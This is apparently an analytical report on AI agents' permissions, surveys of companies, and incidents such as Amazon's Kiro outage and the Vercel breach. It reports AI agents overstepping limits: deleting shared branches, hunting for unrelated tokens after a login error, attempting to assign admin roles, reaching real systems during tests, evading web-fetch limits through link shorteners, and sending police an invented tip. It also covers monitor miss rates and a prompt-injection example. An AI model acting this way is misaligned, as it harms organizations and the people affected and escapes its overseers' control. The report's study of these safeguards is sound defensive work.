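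A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all permission checks. At least once, 62 per cent of users had used this mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, though a single click was enough to count. Some of the bypassed sessions presumably ran in isolated environments, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable. But if a company relies on a person to approve each command, any bypassed session on an ordinary work computer lacks that safeguard, even though nobody has changed the policy.

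Anthropic also examined whether manual approval prevented harm. It used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in. The model looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database. It found such harm in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions where a second model reviewed the agent's actions.

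Anthropic cited this result when it made automated review the default, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under automated review, the rate for that mode would look lower even if the review prevented nothing. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What changes with experience

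Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

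This could mean that users become less careful as harmless sessions add up, as Vaughan's account of NASA would predict. Anthropic instead favors the explanation that users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits Anthropic's explanation better, since users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

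But interruptions could rise without any increase in attention. A user who sees permission prompts can stop an action by refusing it, while a user who has turned them off has to interrupt the agent. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore simply replace refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards manual approval.

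Users' reasons for interrupting also suggest that they were mainly monitoring whether the work was going well. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, although some corrections may have stopped one. An agent can do good work with far more access than it needs, so this kind of monitoring could miss excessive permissions.

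In 12 per cent of the cases where the agent stopped on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access. Each of these requests could lead to a local grant, but Anthropic doesn't report how often users agreed or how much access they gave.

The most experienced users were an unusual group and may have been more permissive from the start. The comparison, which Anthropic published on February 18, 2026, covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The figures for new users also include people who later stopped using the program, so part of the change may come from which users stayed.

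Independent records give a somewhat different picture. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in about 46 per cent, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. This pushback came only after the agent had finished its turn, so it could lead to better code but was too late to prevent anything the agent had done in that turn.

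The interruption rate stayed between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent whether the agent had written none, some or nearly all of the code that the developer kept. Users who handed over more of the work therefore showed no clear sign of taking less care, which would lower the rate, or of monitoring the agent more closely, which would raise it. However, the analysis doesn't separate manual from automatic approval, so it can't directly test Anthropic's explanation.

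Baumann and colleagues also scanned the code for security flaws. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. Users pushed back about equally often in both cases. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that people can correct an agent often and still miss its security mistakes.

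Researchers could test whether monitoring has replaced approval by inserting harmless test errors into automatically approved sessions and recording whether users stop the agent before an error takes effect. If experienced users are monitoring well, they should catch about as many errors as people who approve every action. If they have become less careful, they should catch fewer as they gain experience.

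Following the same people across different kinds of work would also help. A careful user might approve everything automatically in a test environment but turn the approval prompts back on for a production system. Someone who had grown careless would be more likely to use automatic approval for both.

Even good monitoring can substitute for limits on an agent only when mistakes can be undone. Anthropic examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with a person involved are probably lower.

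### What companies report about their agents

Usage records from one product can't show how many organizations have lost track of their agents' permissions. Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections within a company's network, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers about this. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70 per cent said they now let AI take decisions or actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. A company that had delegated a single minor decision could also say yes. But 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

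*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey covering ten markets. Twenty-six per cent of respondents said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. The same share were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. In these respondents' companies, an agent might eventually widen another agent's access without an employee making the local grant.

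In a smaller survey for Cequence, which sells security for AI agents, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) asked 202 IT and security leaders directly about excess access. All worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. Ninety-four per cent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave agents least-privilege access. So at least 61 per cent were confident without enforcing it. The organizations that didn't enforce it relied on broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never.

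EMA also found that most respondents restricted the outside tools that agents could reach through MCP to a central approved list, but only 49 per cent of those respondents had a dedicated team that regularly maintained and audited it. Many of the others may not be maintaining the list, so a tool could stay on it long after the reason for approving it had gone.

Many companies would find it hard to check their own answers. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. Two in five organizations couldn't reconstruct what an agent had done, and 53 per cent said they logged agents' activity under a developer's identity or personal access token (Riley, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*). The companies that log activity this way may not be able to tell whether an agent or an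 employee caused an incident. Yet 97 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI applications and the components behind them.

### How the question shapes the answer

Other vendors asked about visibility, meaning how much a company can see of its AI systems and their activity. They include Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), which surveyed 292 senior executives as well as ordinary employees, and Netskope (2026). Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps* summarizes a survey by Rubrik of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders. The answers range from 90 to 6 per cent:

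| Sponsor | What respondents said they had | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Confidence in their visibility into AI tools | 90% |
| Illumio | Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% |
| Illumio | The ability to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Rubrik | Full visibility into the agents in their environment | 23% |
| Netskope | A view of the full scope of their AI pipeline | 6% |

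The samples differ, but the wording probably explains much of the range. People readily say they have some visibility, but fewer say yes when the question contains "every" or "full". Illumio's two figures are the most useful because the same people gave both answers. At least 35 per cent of them claimed visibility but couldn't audit every action.

*Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on another survey, in which 77 per cent of respondents hesitated to let AI act without human approval. In Illumio's survey, 70 per cent had given up some approvals. These results can both be true, because a company can hesitate to give up an approval and still do it.

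Incident rates also vary with the definition. In Illumio's survey, 76 per cent had seen at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign. EMA found that an agent had acted outside its intended scope at 65 per cent of organizations, but TechInformed reports that 36 per cent had only near misses and 29 per cent suffered a measurable impact. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, puts the share with an agent-related incident at nearly half. Of these figures, the 29 per cent is the best guide to how often agents cause real harm, although it depends on what respondents considered measurable.

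The sponsors' interests are another reason to treat these surveys with caution. Each vendor chooses the questions and the headline results, and each sells a remedy for the problem it reports. Illumio found too few limits on what agents can reach, while Cequence found too few checks when agents act. Both findings may be true, but a vendor is unlikely to publicize a survey showing that customers don't need its product. Respondents may also know little about what individual teams have granted. They are probably more reliable when they admit weaknesses than when they express confidence, since few people would invent a failure in a department they run.

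### Over-privileged AI and reported incidents

In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), 76 per cent of organizations that gave AI systems more access than they needed reported an incident, compared with 17 per cent of those that applied least privilege. For the survey, a research firm interviewed 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone in December 2025. They were in the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. Teleport sells access control for computing infrastructure, and it wrote in its press release (2026) that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate.

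The difference in incident rates between the two groups is too large to be a sampling accident. Seventy per cent of respondents said their AI had more access than a person in the same role would get. The over-privileged group must have been about that size to produce the overall incident rate of 59 per cent, so the other group would have contained about 60 organizations, around ten of which reported an incident. With so few organizations, that group's 17 per cent rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 to 28 per cent, which is still far below the over-privileged group's 76 per cent.

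Even so, the correlation doesn't show that excess access caused the incidents. Companies that use AI heavily have more opportunities for an incident, and they may also grant more access. Suppose that 80 per cent of heavy users and 10 per cent of light users have an incident, whatever access they grant. If heavy users make up 90 per cent of the over-privileged group and 10 per cent of the other group, the incident rates will be 73 and 17 per cent. These rates are close to Teleport's result, although access has no effect in the example.

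In Teleport's data, organizations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the rest. Confidence is unlikely to have caused that many incidents, and the confident organizations had probably deployed more AI. Incident rates also varied by industry, from 84 per cent in financial services to 36 per cent in media and entertainment. Teleport calls access the strongest predictor of incidents it found, but it reports no analysis that compares organizations with similar amounts of AI in the same industry, so differences in deployment or industry may explain part of that result.

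The incident may also have changed how respondents answered the question about access. After an agent deletes the wrong database, its owner is likely to conclude that it had too much access, while an identical agent that has caused no trouble may still seem properly limited. The incident rate also includes the 24 per cent of organizations that suspected an incident but couldn't prove it. Respondents who worry about AI may be more likely both to suspect incidents and to describe their agents' access as excessive.

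Excess access probably causes some of the incidents. An agent can't misuse a permission it can't exercise, and light use of AI would have to be very unevenly distributed to explain the whole gap. But the survey can't show how much of the gap would disappear if companies reduced their agents' access, so "4.5 times" is not an estimate of the benefit of least privilege.

### Where records and answers clash

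Nearly every leader in EMA's survey was confident that agents had no excess access, but about half of Claude Code's command-line users had a rule that let the agent run almost any command. Both findings could be true, because Claude Code's users include individuals with no employer to set limits, and EMA's respondents were describing many kinds of agents. Still, the gap is wide enough that the leaders' confidence is hard to accept without evidence from their own companies.

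When asked in a survey whether agents need approval, a security chief is likely to answer based on the company's policy. Security teams often can't see developers' saved rules and permission modes, so a chief can describe the policy accurately and still be wrong about how the agents work in practice.

Okta found a similar gap when it surveyed executives and employees separately. Ninety-five per cent of executives were confident that employees used AI responsibly, but 52 per cent of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval. Both figures are self-reported, but the employees' answer is more credible because they have little reason to admit to a breach they haven't committed.

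Usage records also have biases. Anthropic decides which totals to release, and its data come mostly from software development, where people can test an agent's work more easily than in law or medicine. Usage records are still better evidence of what users allow than surveys are, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or knowledge of the rules. To learn whether a central limit still works, a company would have to compare its policy with the settings and credentials its own teams use.

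## Incidents in which local access got past a company-wide safeguard

After an incident, a company usually has to compare its policy with the access its agents actually had, and a few companies have published part of what they found. All the public accounts have gaps, but the most useful concern Amazon, Anthropic and the web-hosting company Vercel. The important details in each case are who granted the access, which central limit should have prevented the harm, why it didn't, and what the company changed afterwards.

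### Amazon's deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources the system ran on. This caused a 13-hour disruption to a service that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported this in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, citing four people familiar with the matter.

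Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not need it in this case. Kiro also asks for authorization before it acts, unless someone changes that default. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

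In a public reply, Amazon called the interruption brief and "extremely limited". It affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role.

The two sides also disagreed about a second, earlier outage. AWS employees said that another Amazon AI tool had been involved in it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

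According to both accounts of the December outage, the engineer had more access than expected. Neither account identifies who assigned the role, so the engineer's own team may have granted it locally, or central administrators may have assigned it by mistake. In either case, letting the agent work without supervision was a local decision. One senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

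The more important central limit was the requirement for a second person's approval, which did not stop this change. Amazon hasn't explained why the engineers could proceed without it. Afterwards, the company trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so the earlier rule was probably either a custom or a control that people with the wrong role could switch off.

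### Does "user error" settle the matter?

Amazon told the Financial Times that the outage was "user error, not AI error" and that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, since the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is largely right about what to fix. A narrower role would have prevented the outage whatever the agent decided, and an engineer with the broad role could have deleted the environment without the agent. Ordinary automation can also do more damage than an agent. Two months earlier, a 15-hour AWS outage took many companies' websites and apps offline, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

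The AI may still have made a difference. The outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and a decision to delete. An engineer can hold such a role for years without ever considering deleting a live environment to fix a fault. Nobody outside Amazon knows what this engineer would have done alone, but the agent chose deletion, and nothing in the employees' account suggests that anyone checked that choice first.

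Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That comparison matters, but Amazon has not published data that would let others check it. They would need the rate of harmful changes by agents and the rate by engineers who had the same roles and did similar work. Even if the rates were equal, agents might make more changes in total, and the same broad role would then cause more outages per year.

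"User error" is also a poor description of a misconfigured role, because someone defined the role, someone assigned it, and no check caught the mistake before an agent used it. Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked whether they did. Rasmussen's theory would predict shortcuts under such pressure, although nothing published links the target to this outage.

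In March 2026, Amazon's retail business called engineers to a meeting about several outages of its website and app. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", and listed new uses of generative AI with safeguards "not yet fully established" among the contributing factors, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for AI-assisted work.

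A person made that change, so it is limited evidence about agents' permissions. But the explanation is more useful than "user error" because it treats mistakes as normal and focuses on why the system did not contain them. The same question applies to December's outage, whether the engineer or the agent was to blame.

The public may also not learn which incidents involved AI. Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that Amazon deleted the reference to AI's role from its internal document before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected an error, as Amazon's later statement suggests, or it may have removed an embarrassing fact. Such edits affect any count of AI incidents that relies on company documents.

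### Vercel and the "Allow All" grant

In Vercel's security breach, an attacker stole the access that an employee had given to AI agents. As far as anyone has reported, the agents themselves did nothing wrong.

In June 2025, Context.ai launched the AI Office Suite, a self-service product whose agents prepared presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so if it reviews suppliers before signing contracts, it probably never reviewed Context.ai.

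The company-wide safeguard should have been Vercel's control over which outside applications could connect to its Google Workspace, which holds the company's email and documents. According to Context.ai, Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" the employee to grant these broad permissions. If so, the employee didn't bypass a technical limit, because Vercel had left that choice to its staff. Context.ai has an interest in pointing to Vercel's settings, since its own systems had lost the token. But Vercel (2026) neither confirms nor disputes the claim in its bulletin, which doesn't mention those settings.

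The attack began at Context.ai, where malware on an employee's computer stole login details in about February 2026, according to a reconstruction in Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026). The attacker used them to enter Context.ai's cloud account and take customers' OAuth tokens, including the Vercel employee's. With that token, the attacker got into the employee's Google account, then took over the employee's account at Vercel and moved into Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker could read some customers' environment variables, which are settings where developers often store passwords and keys for other services.

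Neither company's bulletin explains exactly how the attacker got from the Google account into Vercel's systems. Even so, the incident shows why effective authority matters more than the list of permissions on a consent screen. The employee agreed to let an office assistant use a Google account. With the stolen token, the attacker went through that account to reach the secrets of Vercel's customers, most of whom had presumably never heard of Context.ai.

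A second safeguard failed for a similar reason. Vercel let customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", and the attacker apparently could not read the variables they had marked. But Trend Micro notes that this protection was off by default, so developers had to turn it on for each variable, and any they didn't mark were left without it.

Context.ai had detected the intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate and warned one customer. Only in April, after it had shut down the product, did Context.ai learn, partly from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken users' tokens as well. Vercel told affected customers to replace their exposed keys, introduced "stronger defaults" for environment variables and closed the incident on October 16. In its bulletin, Vercel listed improvements to the product it sells but did not say whether it had also restricted the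 applications its own employees may authorize.

It is also unclear when the employee signed up and whether they were still using the product in March. If they had tried it once the previous summer and forgotten it, an expiry date on the grant would have prevented the breach. If they used it every day, the problem was the breadth of the grant. Trend Micro notes that OAuth tokens keep working after a user changes their password, and that companies rarely audit them after the first authorization. It also says many Google Workspace plans keep OAuth logs for only six months. If Vercel had such a plan and the employee signed up before mid-October 2025, the log of the grant would have expired before Vercel announced the breach on April 19.

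### What Anthropic's agents tried to do

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior. In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to an overeager model taking initiative in ways the user didn't intend.

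This explains the agents' behavior but not their access. Anthropic hasn't said who let these agents write to a shared repository or connect to a production database, or whether an internal rule should have prevented it. Some of the access may have been legitimate, since engineers sometimes need an agent to delete a remote branch. In that case, the agent misused a reasonable permission.

In another case from the log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it began searching settings and configuration files for other tokens. Those tokens belonged to other work, and nobody had granted them to the agent in the ordinary sense. Because the agent could reach them, they added to its effective authority without appearing among its permissions.

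In the most relevant case for local grants, an employee asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action, as Anthropic reported in August 2026. The excess access would have come entirely from the agent's choice. If the role had been assigned, it would have looked like any other assignment in the company's records.

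Anthropic doesn't report whether the agent could have completed that assignment. Cloud platforms normally let only highly privileged accounts give others full control. If the agent had such an account, someone had already given it far more access than a billing task required, and the check was compensating for that. Otherwise, the platform would have refused the request anyway, and the incident was less serious than it sounds.

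Auto mode also stopped an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The central safeguard worked in both of these cases. Companies have the least reason to investigate and publish such cases, and Anthropic published these while promoting the safeguard.

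Anthropic tested an earlier version of that safeguard on 52 real actions in which agents had gone too far, and it missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Sometimes it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session, so an automated reviewer can evidently rely on precedent much as NASA did.

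### When internet access was the permission

Several incidents in 2026 happened while AI developers and a government institute were testing Anthropic's models. In all of them, the important permission was internet access.

Four of the incidents took place during cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built for Anthropic. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet, and Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. The network did not enforce the central limit stated in the instructions, and neither the model nor, apparently, the people running the tests knew this.

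Anthropic has since deployed a classifier that monitors for a model probing its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, when the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This responds directly to the failure because the classifier checks the model's actual connection rather than relying on the one described in its instructions.

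By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately enabled internet access for a test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Enabling internet access was the institute's standard practice for these tests, so no local team had bypassed a central rule. The institute has since changed the practice.

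In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further, less severe cases from its evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department an invented tip about a homicide, which began "I may have information regarding this case", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

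In some of these evaluations, Anthropic deliberately enabled internet access to grade Claude on real tasks. The report doesn't identify who made that decision for each test or whether a company-wide rule covered it. Web access was hardly excessive for a task that required it, but an on-or-off permission can't let an agent read a police website while preventing it from submitting a false tip.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. According to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026), the new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but it is a weak test because Anthropic already knew about those cases, and unfamiliar ones will be harder to catch.

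### Too much access or too much initiative

A company can give an agent too much access, and an agent can also exceed its instructions with access that was appropriate. Reports of incidents often mix the two, although they call for different remedies:

| Incident | How the access arose | Did the agent exceed its instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, deleted environment | A role broader than expected | Unknown, because the instructions are not public |
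| Vercel, stolen token | An employee chose "Allow All" and company settings permitted it | No, an attacker used the token |
| Anthropic, billing access | Unknown | Yes, but a check blocked it |
| Anthropic, partner's security tests | A misconfigured connection | Yes, it reached real systems in a test meant to be simulated |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Access enabled on purpose | Yes, in nine of 43 runs |
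| Anthropic, real websites | Enabled on purpose in some tests | Yes |

The Vercel incident is the clearest case of excessive local permissions. A narrower grant would have given the attacker less to steal, while better behavior by Context.ai's agents would have made no difference. The Amazon incident is probably another such case, although the agent's choice to delete a live environment also contributed. The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute stemmed mostly from how the agents behaved, so they are weaker evidence that permissions granted by teams erode central limits.

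The distinction has limits, because an agent can exceed its instructions only as far as its access allows. Anthropic's overeager agent could not have deleted a shared branch if its credentials had been read-only. Reducing access therefore protects against both problems, but it also prevents the agent from doing work that requires that access. When Anthropic disconnected its evaluations from the internet, it prevented further false tips but temporarily gave up testing how Claude behaves on live websites.

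Outsiders often can't tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions, because companies publish what the agent did but not what it was asked to do. Kiro may have stayed within its instructions if Amazon's engineers told it to fix the fault by any means, but not if they asked for a small repair. Knowing the exact request would settle more of Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times than further argument over the term "user error".

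### Harmless grants and unpublished cases

These cases became public because employees talked to a newspaper about Amazon, Vercel had to warn customers whose secrets an attacker had read, and Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found. A broad grant that an agent never misused would not have come to light in any of these ways. Hindsight also makes the decisive permission look more obvious than it was when someone granted it, as with the O-rings.

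Collecting more incidents would not show whether broad access raises the risk. If 70 per cent of organizations give their AI broad access, as Teleport's survey suggests, about 70 per cent of incidents would involve it even if it had no effect on risk. Researchers would also need to know how often similar agents with narrow access cause trouble, and incident reports leave those agents out.

Vercel's bulletin suggests that many harmless cases may be missing. It says the compromise of Context.ai's application potentially affected hundreds of users across many organizations. Some of those users presumably also granted broad access to company accounts, but Vercel is the only organization that either bulletin names as having suffered an intrusion through the application. Perhaps the attacker ignored the others, or their employers had stricter settings. Some organizations may also have been breached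 without noticing or disclosing it.

Anthropic has published the number of transcripts it searched for incidents, a figure that is rarely available. It found the first three break-ins in its partner's tests by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one per 47,000. After finding a fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others of similar severity. The four incidents amount to about one per 120 million transcripts. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, mostly because the larger collection includes so much work with little opportunity for such an incident. Neither rate measures harm per excessive permission, which would require a count of the agents that had access they didn't need.

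Anthropic also found that models had used various misconfigurations in its isolated test environments, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. This supports the view that mistakes in access often do no serious harm. But Anthropic could search its transcripts afterward, and the isolation presumably limited what any one mistake could do. A business whose agents share employees' tokens may have neither advantage.

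The published cases are probably atypical in other ways too. Anthropic and the UK institute were testing powerful models, sometimes with safeguards removed to measure what the models could do. Amazon is large enough to write a postmortem about a cost-reporting tool in one region, and prominent enough for a newspaper to report the incident. A small company whose agent overwrites a customer list may restore a backup and tell nobody. Companies may also be more willing to disclose incidents that someone else started or that they stopped in time.

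Trend Micro revised its published timeline of the Vercel attack within days. It first dated the start to June 2024 and concluded that the attacker had gone undetected for 22 months. After Context.ai published its bulletin, Trend Micro moved the start to February 2026 and cut the period to about two months. The attacker may therefore have used a token that was less than a year old, and possibly one that the employee still wanted, rather than the old, forgotten permission that the original dates suggested.

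## Limits that teams cannot loosen

Vercel could have let its employees try new AI tools and still blocked any outside application that asked for full access to a company account. With this approach, an organization leaves most grants to its teams but sets a ceiling, a central limit that a technical control enforces and no local grant can exceed. Teams keep the decisions they are best placed to make, such as which tools a job needs. The ceiling protects the company only if it blocks the dangerous permissions and covers every route an agent can use.

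### One request, three limits

Parkinson and colleagues propose giving each agent a small amount of authority that it always has. The agent's owner sets in advance how much more the agent can request when a task requires it. The organization's security function sets a ceiling on what any owner can allow. The system that issues the agent's credentials checks each request against these limits, so the agent can't exceed them by arguing persuasively for more access.

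In the GitHub example, 48 of the user's 50 repositories are private. The baseline lets the agent read issues in the two public ones. The envelope covers reading and writing code in all 50 and opening pull requests (proposed changes to a project). The ceiling forbids deletion and administrative changes. Following Meta's Rule of Two, it also forbids combining untrusted input, private data and a way to send data out, all at once.

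Suppose the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The baseline doesn't include reading code, so the agent requests read access. The request is within the envelope and doesn't violate the ceiling, so the system grants it without asking the user. Six minutes later, the agent has found the fault and gets write access in the same way. It finishes the repair after another six minutes and gives up both permissions. The user's only decision about access was to set the envelope before the task began.

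If the agent had asked to delete the repository, the system would have refused, whatever the user wanted. It would also have refused if the repair had needed a file from a private repository, because the agent could already read text from strangers and publish changes. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner could approve a one-time exception in such cases. That would let the work continue, but it would also let a local decision exceed the ceiling. A company would have to decide whether owners can approve these exceptions or only the security department can.

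The example also includes an attack, in which an instruction planted in a public issue tells the agent to collect and publish private code. The agent reads eight private repositories, which the envelope allows, but the system blocks its request to open a public pull request. The system blocks a second request 29 minutes later, after the agent has lost access to the private code, because that code may still be in the agent's context. The ceiling prevents the leak, but only a narrower envelope would have kept the agent from reading the code. These results come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, and nobody has tried the design with real teams.

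An owner might keep widening the envelope to avoid interruptions until only the ceiling limits the agent. The ceiling fails if the agent can avoid the issuing system, for example through a tool that has kept an old token, or if someone labels a tool as having no outward channel when it has one. Even leading AI companies have incomplete coverage. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's monitoring covered most but not all of its internal agent activity, as Cross (2026) reported in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*.

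A ceiling matters most for actions that nobody can undo. A few minutes of access is enough to leak a file, so Parkinson and colleagues want the ceiling to forbid irreversible actions or require approval for each one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* likewise recommends stricter limits on deleting a database or sending an external email than on flagging a database entry or drafting an email.

### Ceilings in cloud platforms

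Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, already offers a similar control. *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* explains that a user or role with a permissions boundary can do only what both the boundary and its own policy allow. If a team gives its agent's role permission to read logs, write to storage and delete databases, but the boundary covers only logs and storage, the agent can't delete a database. The boundary doesn't grant anything itself, so the team still has to choose the role's permissions.

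AWS recommends boundaries mainly for companies whose developers create roles themselves. A central administrator can let developers create a role only if they attach a specified boundary to it. Developers then don't have to wait for approval of each role, and the boundary limits the damage that an overly broad role can do. But the administrator has to impose this condition on everyone who can create roles. Roles created earlier, or under an exemption, may have no boundary. A boundary wide enough for a whole department's work will also leave many of its agents with more access than they need.

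Companies can set limits for all their cloud accounts at once with service control policies. AWS notes that these don't affect users or roles from accounts outside the organization, so they won't restrict a supplier's agent that a team's storage settings let in. A resource control policy can close this gap because it applies to the storage itself, but AWS exempts resources in the organization's management account. A company may therefore need several kinds of limit, each with different gaps.

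A cloud ceiling applies even when nobody is paying attention to a request. If Amazon had used one to bar deletion of live environments, its agent could not have deleted the environment in December, even with the misconfigured role. Amazon's engineers would also have needed another way to delete an environment when they had good reason to. AWS's documentation explains how these controls work but doesn't measure how often companies leave gaps in them.

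### Settings on developers' machines

A company can also restrict the agent program itself. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, Claude Code gives an organization's managed settings priority over those of users and projects, although for a few settings a developer's stricter choice still applies. One sample policy stops the agent from reading files where developers often keep passwords and disables the mode that skips permission checks. It also makes Claude Code ignore any permission rules that developers have saved, so a broad rule such as "allow python" has no effect. Without this last restriction, teams can still save their own rules, but those rules cannot allow anything the central policy forbids.

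Developers who are administrators of their own computers can edit the policy file, so device-management software may have to restore it regularly. The policy doesn't apply if they use another company's agent or call a model from their own program. A model set in the policy is only a default unless the company also restricts which models are available. This restriction matters because some models were much more likely than others to use excessive privileges in the experiments on tool choice.

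A policy can also stop working without anyone trying to avoid it. Suppose a company puts a file on every laptop that forbids agents from reading a folder of passwords. Months later, an administrator sets a default model in Anthropic's web console. The console's settings rank above the file, and unless the company has chosen to combine its policies, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source and ignores nearly everything in the others. The ban no longer applies on laptops that receive the console's settings, even though the file is unchanged.

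Claude Code shows no warning when this happens, but a status command lists the policies it skipped. Sessions that run on Anthropic's servers don't read the laptop's file, and sessions in Cowork, the desktop agent, never fetch the console's settings. A company that relies on only one of these routes could believe that a policy covers all of its employees' work when it covers only some of it.

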